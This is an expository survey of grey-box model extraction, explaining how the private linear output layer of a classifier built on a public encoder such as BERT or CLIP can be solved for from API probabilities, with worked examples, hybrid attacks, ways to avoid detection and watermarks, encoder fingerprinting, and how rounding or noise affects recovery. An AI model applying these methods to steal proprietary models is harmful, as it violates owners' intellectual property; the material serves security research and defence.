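# Recovering the Secret Output Layer of a Language Model Built on a Public Encoder

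## The simplest case: a known encoder and a secret linear head

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model from its responses to queries. The target is usually a model that a company keeps on its own servers and offers through an API, which accepts an input and returns a prediction without revealing the model's parameters. Many text classifiers are built on a public pre-trained encoder such as BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that anyone can download. The company adds a small output layer and trains that layer on its own data to sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, so only the output layer is private. *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) showed that an outsider can compute this layer from the API's responses by solving linear equations.

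Such a classifier has two parts. The encoder, g, turns a text x into an embedding y = g(x), a vector of n numbers; for the common version called BERT-base, n is 768. The head turns the embedding into one score per class. It consists of a matrix of weights A, with one row for each of the m classes and one column for each entry of the embedding, and a list of m biases, b. The scores z = Ay + b go by the name of logits. Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The API returns the logarithms of these probabilities, which makes the whole target

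h(x) = log softmax(A g(x) + b).

For a single class i, with aᵢ for the i-th row of A, the log-probability that comes back is

pᵢ = aᵢ·y + bᵢ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

Everything complicated about the model is in g. Given y, the rest of the model computes only a weighted sum for each class and one normalising term shared by all classes.

### Training a copy and solving for the weights

The obvious way to copy a classifier is to train another one on its answers. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, did this to classifiers built on BERT. They sent texts to the target, recorded the answers, and fine-tuned a fresh public BERT on the pairs. This worked even when the texts were random strings of words. With 67,349 such queries, which cost about $62, they obtained a copy of a sentiment classifier that labelled 90.1% of held-out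 sentences correctly, compared with 93.1% for the original. This method, called learning-based extraction, produces a model that behaves much like the target but has different weights.

A copy can be judged by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, or by its agreement with the target, the share of inputs on which both predict the same class, whether or not that class is right. The copy just described had 92.8% agreement. A copy that corrects the target's mistakes gains accuracy but loses agreement. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call agreement "fidelity" and found a limit to how much of it training alone can achieve. Using a set of small pictures of clothing, they trained copies with the same data, starting weights and order of training examples as the original, so that only slight irregularities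 in the graphics chips' arithmetic differed. The copies still agreed with the original on at most 93.7% of the test images.

Algebraic extraction involves no training, so that ceiling does not apply to it. The attacker treats each answer as an equation in the unknown parameters and solves for them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recovered logistic regressions this way. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed how to recover small neural networks from their gradients, and Jagielski and colleagues replaced the gradients with differences between nearby answers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended the method to deeper networks. The neural network attacks require the attacker to choose the inputs. A head's inputs are embeddings,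 so the attacker would have to invert the encoder to find a text that produces the chosen embedding. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the attacker only needs to know the head's inputs.

That step is a modest extension of earlier work. Tramèr's attack on logistic regression already worked with random inputs, and Jagielski's attack on two-layer networks ends by solving for the last layer with least squares once the layer before it is known. The 2021 attack adds a way to handle softmax using only linear algebra, and the observation that an attacker can use a public encoder to compute the inputs to the last layer of a very large model.

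### The assumptions

Black-box access means the attacker knows nothing about a model's interior, and white-box access means the attacker knows all of it. The attack on a secret head falls between the two, so it is called grey-box. The attacker can query the target and has full knowledge of the public encoder underneath. The simplest form of the attack requires three assumptions.

- The encoder is public, the attacker knows which one it is, and its weights did not change while the head was being trained. An encoder left alone in this way is a frozen encoder. The embedding that the attacker computes at home is then exactly the one inside the target.
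- The head is a single linear layer. A further private layer between encoder and head would spoil the equations. A further public layer would not, because the attacker could count it as part of the encoder.
- The API returns a probability for every class, at full numerical precision.

The attacker needs neither the training data nor any labelled examples, and can use ordinary text as queries. All three assumptions can fail in practice. Many owners fine-tune the encoder along with the head, and many APIs round their answers or omit some classes.

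### From answers to equations

Suppose first that the API returned the raw logits. If the attacker could choose embeddings freely, they could recover the weights one column at a time. For example, adding 1 to the third entry of an embedding would change the logits by the third column of A. But nobody can write texts whose embeddings differ in exactly this way.

The way round is to notice that z = Ay + b is an affine function, the many-dimensional relative of a straight line. Two points fix a line wherever they happen to fall, provided they are distinct. In the same way, n + 1 embeddings fix an affine function of n variables wherever they happen to fall, provided they do not all lie in some flat subset of lower dimension. The attacker collects texts, runs each through the public encoder, and writes each embedding as a column with a constant 1 placed on top. The columns form a matrix Y with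 n + 1 rows. The answers form a matrix Z with one row per class, and the unknown biases and weights satisfy

(b, A) Y = Z.

With n + 1 suitable columns, Y is invertible, and multiplying Z by the inverse of Y gives b and A exactly. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 2. Recovering b and A for BERT-base would take 769 texts.

Real APIs return probabilities, and softmax appears to wreck the linearity, because the normalising term mixes all the logits together inside a logarithm. Tramèr and colleagues had met the same difficulty with multi-class regression models. They described the equations as non-linear with no analytic solution, and fitted the parameters by numerical optimisation. The 2021 paper has a shorter way out. The normalising term is the same for every class, so subtracting the log-probability of class 1 from that of class i removes it:

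pᵢ − p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·y + (bᵢ − b₁).

The attacker can compute the left side from the API's answer. The right side is linear in unknowns that do not depend on the text, which are the weights and bias of class i relative to those of class 1. Each query gives one such equation for each of the m − 1 other classes, and each of these classes has its own n + 1 unknowns, so the number of texts required is still n + 1, however many classes there are. To solve for the unknowns, the attacker stacks the left-hand differences into a matrix D with m − 1 rows, sets the weights and bias of class 1 to zero, and solves the same kind of system as before, with D in place of Z.

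The choice of class 1 as the reference is arbitrary. If the API returns plain probabilities, the attacker takes their logarithms. As Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues note, the calculation resembles softmax regression, a standard statistical technique. But statisticians use softmax regression to find the parameters that best fit noisy data, while the attacker wants to recover the fixed set of parameters that produced the answers, using as few queries as possible.

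### What no query can reveal

The solution gives the differences between classes but not the full row of weights that the owner's head has for each class. No method that uses only probabilities can recover the missing part. Adding the same vector c to every row of A and the same number d to every bias raises every logit for an embedding y by c·y + d. This leaves the softmax output unchanged, because each exponential and the sum in the denominator grow by the same factor, which cancels. The altered head therefore returns the same probabilities as the original for every text, and no number of queries can tell them apart. This is Proposition 3 of the 2021 paper.

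The same cancellation makes the loss harmless. The recovered head is the owner's head with a₁ subtracted from every row and b₁ from every bias, which is one of the shifts just described. By Proposition 4, it gives exactly the owner's probabilities on every input, so anything computed from those probabilities, such as their sensitivity to a small change in the embedding, is also the same.

A head has m(n + 1) parameters, and the attacker can recover (m − 1)(n + 1) differences. For a two-class sentiment model on BERT-base, this means 769 numbers out of 1,538. The other half has no effect on what the classifier does. Such ambiguities are common in neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues point out that in many networks, multiplying the weights going into a unit by a positive constant and dividing the weights going out by the same constant leaves every output unchanged, so an attacker can't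 recover the exact original weights of those networks either.

### A worked example

Take a toy classifier with two-dimensional embeddings and three classes. The rows of A are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and b = (0.5, 0, −0.5). The attacker knows none of this, but has three texts whose embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Since n + 1 = 3, three should be enough. The API's answers, to three decimals, and the differences that follow from them are these:

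| Embedding | Log-probabilities of classes 1, 2, 3 | Classes 2 and 3 minus class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.680, −1.180, −1.680 | −0.5, −1 |
| (1, 0) | −0.241, −1.741, −3.241 | −1.5, −3 |
| (0, 1) | −1.869, −0.369, −1.869 | 1.5, 0 |

At the embedding (0, 0) the weights contribute nothing, so the first row gives the relative biases, −0.5 for class 2 and −1 for class 3. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the difference for class 2 from −0.5 to −1.5, so its first relative weight is −1. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1) changes the same difference from −0.5 to 1.5, so its second relative weight is 2. The same steps for class 3 give −2 and 1. The recovered relative weights, (−1, 2) for class 2 and (−2, 1) for class 3, match the true head, since (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2) and (−1, 1) − (1, 0) = (−2, 1).

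For a new embedding, (2, 3), the owner's head produces the logits 2.5, 6 and 0.5. The recovered head, with zeros for class 1, produces 0, 3.5 and −2. The lost shift makes each recovered logit lower by 2.5, so both heads still give class 2 a probability of about 96.7%.

### Why the attacker sends more than n + 1 queries

Real embeddings are less tidy than those in the example, and computers store numbers with limited precision. A weight is in effect a ratio, the change in an answer divided by the change in the embedding that caused it. If two embeddings differ by only 0.001 in some direction, an error of 0.00001 in the answer becomes an error of 0.01 in the weight. With exactly n + 1 texts, a few such small differences can make the inverse of Y inaccurate. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues call the computation numerically unstable for this reason, and in practice they gather more texts than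 the theory requires.

The system then has more equations than unknowns, and rounding will usually prevent any single head from satisfying all of them exactly. The attacker takes the least-squares solution, which is the head that minimizes the sum of the squared discrepancies. If the answers were exact, the discrepancies would be zero and the result would again be the exact relative head. When rounding makes the answers slightly wrong, the extra texts average out part of the error and make it more likely that the embeddings are well spread in every direction.

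### Which embeddings will do

The argument so far requires "suitable" embeddings. To guarantee them, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues assume that the encoder's outputs are uniformly distributed in an n-dimensional cube. Their Proposition 1 states that up to n vectors drawn this way are linearly independent with probability 1, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The proof relies on volume. Fewer than n vectors span a subspace of lower dimension, which takes up no volume in the cube, so the next vector drawn lands in it with probability zero. The system with biases needs n + 1 columns with the constant 1 included, one more than the proposition covers, but the same argument applies to the extra column.

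The premise is false for a language model because real embeddings do not fill a cube evenly. They spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. A footnote in the paper addresses only the objection that a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length allow finitely many embeddings, pointing out that there are still far more of them than the computer's number format can represent. It does not address the shape of the distribution.

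The uniformity assumption is false, but this matters little because the proof uses it only to get a matrix Y of full rank. Any set of texts works if the embeddings, each with its constant 1, span all n + 1 dimensions. In *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, a September 2026 paper on tools that judge whether an image is AI-generated, Yao (2026) proves a version that assumes nothing about distributions. It shows that a softmax head over public image features is exactly recoverable from p queries if the p-by-p matrix of their features is invertible. The count is p rather than p + 1 because Yao's head has no separate bias. The proof uses the same subtraction of log-probabilities, with the last class as the reference, and Yao presents it as a special case of established ideas. In a test on a three-class head over features from CLIP, a public image encoder, the error in the recovered scores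 was about 7 × 10⁻⁸ after 2,048 queries.

If the embeddings do not span all n + 1 dimensions, several heads fit the answers equally well. If the attacker in the worked example had only the embeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the second entry would always be 0, so the second weight of each class could be anything. The candidate heads would still agree on every embedding in the span of the queried ones, because the difference between any two of them gives zero on each queried column and hence on every weighted sum of those columns. At (5, 0), for example, they all correctly put class 2 at −5.5 relative to class 1. They can disagree only at embeddings outside the span, such as (0, 1).

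How much this matters depends on why the span is incomplete. If the queries were too similar, later texts may well fall outside it, and the copy will give wrong outputs for them. If the encoder confines every text to the same flat region, later texts will stay inside that region too, and the ambiguity is as harmless as the common shift.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) documents this second kind of confinement in generative models, whose output layers have a similar form. Many of these models end with LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean and then rescales the vector. The subtraction removes one dimension. LayerNorm then usually adds a fixed vector, which moves the flat region away from the origin. The embeddings then span all n dimensions, but only n of the n + 1 once each has its constant 1. A head with biases placed directly on such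 an output is never unique. For example, the entries of the toy embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) always add up to 1, so one can raise both weights of a class by any amount and lower its bias by the same amount without changing the head's outputs.

GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional embeddings, is a less clear-cut case in the same paper. Across 10,000 queries at the model's default precision, the embeddings varied in only 757 directions. When Carlini, Paleka and colleagues repeated the calculation at higher precision, all 768 directions appeared, but the embeddings varied very little along a dozen or so of them. Limited precision can therefore make embeddings that are full rank in theory appear to have lower rank in practice. The weights along these weak directions are the hardest to recover, but they also affect the classifier's answers the least, because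 hardly any text has an embedding with a large component along them.

An attacker can compute the rank of the matrix Y, and how close Y is to losing rank, before sending any queries, because Y depends only on the chosen texts and the public encoder. If the rank is too low, the attacker can add more varied texts until it stops rising. If a direction is still missing after a wide enough range of texts, the encoder probably does not use it.

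## How the attack performs on frozen and fine-tuned encoders

Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tested the attack in 2021 on classifiers whose training they controlled. They trained classifiers for two standard tasks on each of two public encoders, BERT-base (12 layers) and BERT-small (4 layers and 512-dimensional embeddings). In SST-2, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

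The main variable was the encoder's learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the encoder's weights. The head always trained at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The encoder's rate ran from 0, which leaves the encoder frozen, up to the same 2 × 10⁻⁵. To build a copy, the researchers put the head they had solved for on top of the unmodified public encoder. These are the results at the two ends of the range:

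| Task and encoder | Frozen: target accuracy | Frozen: queries | Frozen: agreement | Fine-tuned: target accuracy | Fine-tuned: queries | Fine-tuned: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT-base | 75% | 769 | 100% | 91% | 1,821 | 83% |
| SST-2, BERT-small | 70% | 513 | 100% | 87% | 1,821 | 79% |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 43% | 1,536 | 100% | 83% | 3,456 | 44% |
| MNLI, BERT-small | 45% | 1,024 | 100% | 77% | 3,584 | 44% |

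The original table lists 1,024 queries for BERT-base on frozen MNLI and 1,536 for BERT-small, and labels both as twice the embedding dimension. That would be 1,536 for BERT-base (2 × 768) and 1,024 for BERT-small (2 × 512), so the two entries appear to be swapped. The table above corrects this.

### Frozen encoders

With a frozen encoder, the attack worked as the theory predicts. On SST-2, the minimum of n + 1 sentences produced a copy that chose the same class as the target on every validation sentence. On MNLI, the attack needed about twice as many queries as the embedding has dimensions. Full agreement is slightly weaker than exact recovery, because a small error in the weights changes the predicted class only for texts near the boundary between two classes.

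The targets, however, were poor classifiers. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI, so a frozen MNLI classifier at 43% had learned very little, and a company would be unlikely to sell it. The training recipe may partly explain this, since 2 × 10⁻⁵ is a small learning rate when the only part being trained is a head that starts from random weights. Still, anyone building on BERT in 2021 had a good reason to fine-tune the encoder even if they weren't worried about theft, because fine-tuning made the classifier more accurate.

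### Why fine-tuning breaks the equations

Fine-tuning changes the embedding of every text. If y is the embedding that the attacker computes with the public encoder, the head inside the target now receives y + δ, where δ is the change for that particular text. The equation for class i becomes

pᵢ − p₁ = (aᵢ − a₁)·y + (bᵢ − b₁) + (aᵢ − a₁)·δ.

The attacker knows y but not δ, so the last term is an error in every equation. Rounding errors average out over more queries, but this error doesn't, because δ depends systematically on the text.

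Fine-tuning would not harm the attack if it only rotated, stretched or shifted all the embeddings together, because the left side would still be an affine function of y. The attacker would then recover a head that differs from the owner's but gives the right answers on the public encoder. The errors come from the part of the change that no affine function of the old embeddings can reproduce. With many queries, least squares converges to the best affine approximation to the target and improves no further. This is consistent with the experiments, in which agreement rose sharply up to about 2n queries and only slowly after that.

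Agreement between the copy and the target fell from 100% as the encoder's learning rate increased, while the target's accuracy rose. The copy's accuracy rose slightly at first, presumably because it was imitating a better classifier, and then fell.

The copy is also a linear head on a frozen encoder, so it has the same limitation as the frozen targets. This explains much of the difference between the tasks. BERT's public embeddings carry a good deal of information about sentiment, and the copies reached 79% to 83% agreement on SST-2. The embeddings carry much less information that a linear head can use about how two sentences relate. On MNLI, the copies reached 44% agreement, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. More queries did not help. In a separate test, a copy of the BERT-small classifier reached 48% agreement with 1,024 queries, slightly more than with 3,584.

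Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues compared their 1,821 queries on SST-2, the task's entire test set, with the 67,349 that Krishna and colleagues had used to train a copy with about 10 points more agreement. This comparison exaggerates the algebraic attack's advantage in queries, because training a copy needs far fewer than 67,349. Krishna and colleagues found that a tenth as many, drawn from Wikipedia sentences, still gave a copy with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the full number. In a later experiment in their 2021 paper, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained a copy on just 1,536 Wikipedia sentences that had 91.6% agreement with a fine-tuned BERT-base classifier. On fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, then, the algebraic attack alone was the weaker method even at a similar number of queries.

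### The hybrid attack

If the public encoder is no longer close enough to the target's, the attacker can try to build one that is. Hybrid extraction does this in four steps.

1. The attacker sends a set of texts to the target and stores the probabilities that come back.
2. The attacker trains a copy on those probabilities, as Krishna and colleagues did.
3. The attacker runs the same texts through the copy's encoder to get new embeddings, which should be nearer to the target's than the public ones were.
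4. The attacker sets up the linear equations with the new embeddings and the stored probabilities, solves them by least squares, and puts the resulting head in place of the trained one.

The last two steps require no further queries and very little computing. They help even though the head from step 2 has already trained on the same answers, because the two heads are fitted to minimise different errors. Training minimises cross-entropy, a measure of the mismatch between two sets of probabilities, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. Least squares minimises the mismatch between differences of log-probabilities, with no penalty.

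Suppose the target gives one of two classes a probability of 99.9% and the copy gives it 99%. The excess cross-entropy is about 0.007, so training on cross-entropy does little to correct the copy. The difference between the two classes' log-probabilities is 6.9 for the target and 4.6 for the copy, which is a large error under least squares. The least-squares head therefore reproduces more of the target's confidence. It does not necessarily pick the same class as the target more often, because the choice of class depends only on which score is highest.

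Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues tried the hybrid on six encoders (BERT-small, DistilBERT, BERT-base, ALBERT, RoBERTa and XLNet) and three tasks, adding AG News, which sorts news articles by topic. They compared it with the purely trained copy at two query budgets. The larger was 10% of the size of the target's training set, which meant 6,734 queries for SST-2, 12,000 for AG News and 39,270 for MNLI. The smaller was 2n. Agreement in four of the 18 cases shows the range:

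| Target | Trained copy, 2n queries | Hybrid, 2n queries | Trained copy, 10% budget | Hybrid, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, SST-2 | 77.3% | 83.8% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 35.0% | 36.8% | 65.4% | 69.4% |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 38.1% | 37.3% | 75.2% | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 91.7% | 81.9% | 92.0% | 92.2% |

At the larger budget, they count the hybrid as the winner in 17 of 18 cases on accuracy and 15 of 18 on agreement. Each count includes one tie at the printed precision, for RoBERTa on SST-2. The largest gains were 3 points of accuracy and 4 of agreement, both for DistilBERT on MNLI. The median gain was 0.3 points in accuracy and about half a point in agreement. On SST-2, two of the six encoders gained only 0.1 points in accuracy, which is one sentence in the 872-sentence validation set. The results don't include any measure of variation between training runs.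 The gains are small, but their consistency across cases suggests that the effect is real.

With 2n queries, the hybrid did worse than the trained copy on accuracy in 10 cases and on agreement in 12. The researchers think this is probably because so few queries do not bring the encoder close enough to the target's. Least squares may add to the problem. With only about two equations per unknown and no penalty on large weights, it can turn small errors in the embeddings into large errors in the weights, especially along directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. This or a similar effect lowered RoBERTa's agreement on AG News by almost 10 points when the new head replaced a trained one that was already good.

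### Ordinary inputs and detection

An API's owner may not be able to detect the attack from its queries. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues say in their abstract that extraction from a frozen encoder is "indistinguishable from legitimate use", because it needs only a small number of ordinary inputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) also describes queries from the target's own domain as the most straightforward approach to extraction.

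The 2021 experiments support the claim about ordinary inputs. The researchers attacked fully fine-tuned targets with 2n queries, using either real inputs from the task's test set or nonsense strings. For BERT-base on SST-2, the copy made from real sentences agreed with the target on 81% of real validation sentences, compared with 63% for the copy made from nonsense. On nonsense inputs, the two copies had similar agreement, at 89% and 90%. Real sentences, which look more like a customer's queries, were therefore also the better choice. The pattern was less consistent on MNLI, where the copy of BERT-base made from real sentence pairs had 41% agreement on real pairs but only 21% on nonsense.

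They did not test the attack against any detection system. They argued that detectors look for queries that deviate from normal traffic, so an attacker who sends normal queries will go undetected. Results from Krishna and colleagues support this argument. Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to separate real MNLI inputs from the artificial ones used in their own attack, with 99.3% accuracy. An API could use such a classifier to flag suspicious queries and answer them at random, but they warned that this defence works only where attackers can't easily collect real inputs. Film reviews are easy to collect, and 769 of them would be normal traffic for many services.

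The claim does not hold for the hybrid attack as the researchers tested it, because they took their queries from Krishna's generator, which makes an MNLI pair by copying a Wikipedia sentence and replacing three of its words. These are the inputs that the classifier recognised. An attacker could use real pairs instead, but would have to find tens of thousands of them.

Watermarking detects theft afterwards. The owner returns a wrong answer to a small random share of queries, records those answers, and later checks whether a suspect model repeats them. When Krishna and colleagues did this to 0.1% of MNLI queries, the copy trained on the answers repeated 52.8% of the wrong labels, compared with 2.8% for a copy trained on clean answers. Watermarking should work much less well against algebraic extraction from a frozen encoder. All the unaltered answers satisfy one set of linear equations, so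 an attacker with queries to spare can find the falsified answers that don't fit, discard them, and solve again.

### Finding out which encoder the target uses

These attacks assume that the attacker knows which public encoder the target contains, though the learning-based attack can also work with a different one. When Krishna and colleagues copied a BERT-base classifier for MNLI, they got 76.3% accuracy starting from the larger BERT-large and 75.7% starting from the matching BERT-base. An attacker who solves equations needs the right encoder to compute the right embeddings.

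Chen, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, showed how to identify the public encoder behind an image classifier. For each candidate encoder, the attacker takes an ordinary image and constructs a second one that looks different but has nearly the same embedding under that candidate. The attacker sends both to the target. If the target uses that encoder, its head receives nearly the same input twice and will usually return the same label, while under any other encoder the two embeddings will usually differ. The attacker picks the candidate with the most matching pairs, or none if that candidate's share of matches falls below a set threshold. The method needs only the top label, and Chen and colleagues report that it still works when the owner has fine-tuned the encoder.

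Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, extended the idea to text and to candidates that the attacker can reach only through an API. They identified the encoder in all 24 image classification services they built, but in only 14 of 24 text classification services. When the method failed, it usually returned no encoder rather than a wrong one. Constructing the inputs cost at most an estimated $400 per candidate, and the attacker can reuse the inputs against any number of targets.

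If the encoder is frozen and the head is linear, there is a simpler way to identify the encoder. With 1,536 answers and 769 unknowns per class, an attacker can solve the equations once for each candidate of BERT-base's size. The right encoder leaves almost no discrepancy, while a wrong one will generally leave a large one, because a linear head on its embeddings can't fit all the answers. This test requires no special inputs and no queries beyond those the attack already uses.

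### Public encoders since 2021

The 2021 figures are for older encoders, and frozen encoders have since become far more useful, at least for images. In a 2025 revision of their paper, Fu and colleagues trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings from CLIP. The classifiers reached 98% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 95% on Food-101, which has 101 kinds of dish. An owner who gets such results from a frozen encoder has less reason to fine-tune it. If the encoder stays frozen and the private part is a single linear layer, the exact form of the attack applies. It does not apply to Fu's classifiers, which had three private layers.

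Even so, knowing the encoder made them much easier to copy by training. Fu and colleagues sent 50,000 unrelated images to a CIFAR-10 classifier built on a ResNet-50 encoder. A copy built on the same encoder agreed with the classifier 98% of the time, a copy built on CLIP 74%, and a network trained from scratch 19%. CLIP is the stronger encoder, so the gap between the first two copies comes from the mismatch. A mismatch did little harm in Krishna and colleagues' experiments because their attacker fine-tuned the whole encoder and could adapt it to the target.

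*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) is a system for private inference, in which a server computes on the user's data without decrypting it. Encrypted computation is slow, so the user runs a frozen public encoder locally and encrypts only the resulting features. The server then applies a small private head. This design creates the grey-box setting, because the user knows both the encoder and the exact input to the head.

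Wei and colleagues were concerned that this makes the head easier to steal, so they designed Gecko, whose head takes features from many layers of the encoder instead of only the last. When both kinds of input contained about 100,000 numbers, copies of a head on last-layer features scored 19 to 27 percentage points higher than copies of Gecko's head. In another test, on photographs in 101 classes, they trained copies with 6,400 queries. The copy of a conventional classifier on the encoder's last layer reached 93.1% accuracy, against the target's 94.5%. The copy of Gecko reached 85.7%, against 95.5%.

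All of these copies came from training, and Wei and colleagues did not test the algebraic attack. Gecko's main version should be vulnerable to it, because the private head is a single linear layer, the features are public, and the user receives every class probability. But with 104,000 features, the attacker needs up to 104,001 queries. The large number of features may also explain why the copy reached just 55.8% even when Wei and colleagues gave the attacker Gecko's exact encoder and trained only the head. The 6,400 answers used for training leave most of the 104,001 unknowns per class undetermined. At Gecko's reported 2.2 seconds per query, collecting enough answers one at a time would take about 64 hours. The encryption scheme computes only approximately, so the answers would contain small errors, and their effect on the solution is untested.

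## What rounded, partial or label-only answers leave recoverable

The exact attack needs a probability for every class at full precision, but the owner of an API can return less. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues expected rounding and added noise to be effective against algebraic attacks, but left testing this to future work. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* lists five levels of answer an API can return: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the top few labels with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw logits.

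### Rounding

In the worked example, the exact probabilities at the embedding (1, 0) are 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. An API that rounds to two decimals returns (0.79, 0.18, 0.04). At (0, 0) it returns (0.51, 0.31, 0.19), and at (0, 1) it returns (0.15, 0.69, 0.15). The attacker takes logarithms, subtracts and solves as before, with these results:

| Answers | Relative weights of class 2 | Relative weights of class 3 |
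|---|---|---|
| Exact | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Two decimals | (−0.98, 2.02) | (−2.00, 0.99) |
| One decimal | (−0.88, 1.76) | (none, 0.92) |

With answers rounded to two decimals, every recovered weight is within 0.03 of the true value. With one decimal, the answer at (1, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0.0). Zero has no logarithm, so the attacker loses the equation for the first weight of class 3. The attacker still knows that class 3 has a probability of at most 0.05 and class 1 of at least 0.75, so the logit of class 3 must be at least 2.7 below that of class 1, but this bounds the weight on one side only. A text with the embedding (−1, 0) works better. The API returns (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the missing weight comes out as −1.83.

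Rounding distorts the logarithms of small probabilities most, because the error in a logarithm is roughly the error in the probability divided by the probability. An error of 0.005 shifts the logarithm by about 0.007 when the probability is 0.7, and by about 0.13 when it is 0.04. The rounding error in the example was smaller because 0.039 is close to 0.04. Rounding therefore protects confident classifiers most. A two-class API that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 and 0.00 whenever the classifier gives one class a probability above 99.5%, so the attacker has to find texts that it classifies less confidently, such as mixed reviews.

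In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues tested how rounding affected their equation-solving attack on multi-class regression models. Rounding to four or five decimals had no effect. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only labels.

### How far rounding can move the weights

Yao proves a limit on the damage. Let h be the true relative weights of one class and ĥ the recovered ones. Let Φ be the matrix whose p rows are the query embeddings, and η the largest error in any log-ratio, meaning the difference between two log-probabilities. Then

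‖ĥ − h‖ ≤ ‖Φ⁻¹‖ · √p · η.

The bound follows from the equation the attacker solves, Φĥ = Φh + e, where e lists the p errors. This gives ĥ − h = Φ⁻¹e. Each error is at most η in size, so e has length at most √p · η, and Φ⁻¹ stretches any vector by at most a factor of ‖Φ⁻¹‖. The length of ĥ − h is therefore at most ‖Φ⁻¹‖ · √p · η. In the worked example, with the constant 1 as a third feature, ‖Φ⁻¹‖ is 1.93 and two-decimal rounding gives an η of 0.026. The bound is then 0.087, and the actual error is 0.03 for class 2 and 0.02 for class 3.

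The bound depends on η, the error in the log-ratios, which becomes infinite if any probability rounds to zero. Yao therefore requires the probabilities to stay away from zero. If every probability is at least 0.1, rounding to two decimals keeps η to about 0.1.

The bound is likely to be very pessimistic for a language model, because the weak directions described earlier make ‖Φ⁻¹‖ large but hardly affect the classifier's answers. The bound also applies only to an attacker who sends the minimum number of queries, and an attacker can send more.

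### Added noise and attackers who adapt

Random noise enters the equations in the same way as rounding error. If the API draws new noise for each query, the attacker can send the same text many times and average the answers. The owner can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the answer for a given text. But the noise still differs between texts, so least squares averages much of it out. If the errors are small and independent, using a hundred times as many texts makes the error in the recovered weights about ten times smaller.

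Studies of other extraction attacks show that such defences are easy to overrate. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that noise or label-only answers would easily break their attack on ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. That attack compares the outputs for almost identical inputs, and rounding removes the tiny differences between those outputs. Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, confirmed that rounding in steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ stopped the attack in all nine trials. They then wrote a version that uses inputs as far apart as possible. It succeeded on all six small networks with steps of up to 2 × 10⁻⁶, though they counted any copy with a relative error below 50% as a success.

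With rounding steps of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the new version succeeded on only one of the six networks. This rounding changed the outputs by about five parts in a million, which few users would notice, so on these networks the defence required less loss of accuracy than the paper's title suggests. However, recovery succeeded with much coarser steps in a preliminary test on a deeper network, so owners can't rely on that threshold.

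*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) reports the same pattern for a layer inside a transformer, the type of network BERT is. When outputs were rounded to four decimals, the recovered weight directions scored 0.33 for how well they matched the true ones. The score rose to 0.92 when the attacker increased the distance between inputs from 0.01 to 0.30. Noise of a similar size gave similar results.

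Algebraic extraction of a head uses ordinary texts, whose embeddings are usually far apart, so rounding in the sixth or tenth decimal should matter much less than it does for methods that depend on tiny differences.

### Yao's comparison of answer types

Yao also measured how much different kinds of answers help an attacker. The targets were tools that sort images into real photographs and the output of four image generators, using a head on frozen CLIP features. The attacker trained a small network on the tool's answers, then used it to alter images slightly so that the tool would misclassify them. The error below is the 95th percentile across validation images for the linear head.

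| What the tool returns | Error of the copy's score | Successful forgeries, linear head | Successful forgeries, two-layer head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five probabilities | 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| One score for "AI-generated" | 0.33 | 91% | 93% |
| The same score in 8 bits | 0.32 | 92% | 97% |
| Top label | 1.00 | 75% | 100% |
| Verdict, real or AI-generated | 0.71 | 100% | 100% |
| Verdict, with the option to abstain | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

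Rounding the score to eight bits, which allows 256 values in steps of about 0.004, gave no protection. But Yao rounded only the single score, and even without rounding the attacker could make only a rough copy from it. So the experiment does not show how well the linear equations would recover the head from five rounded probabilities.

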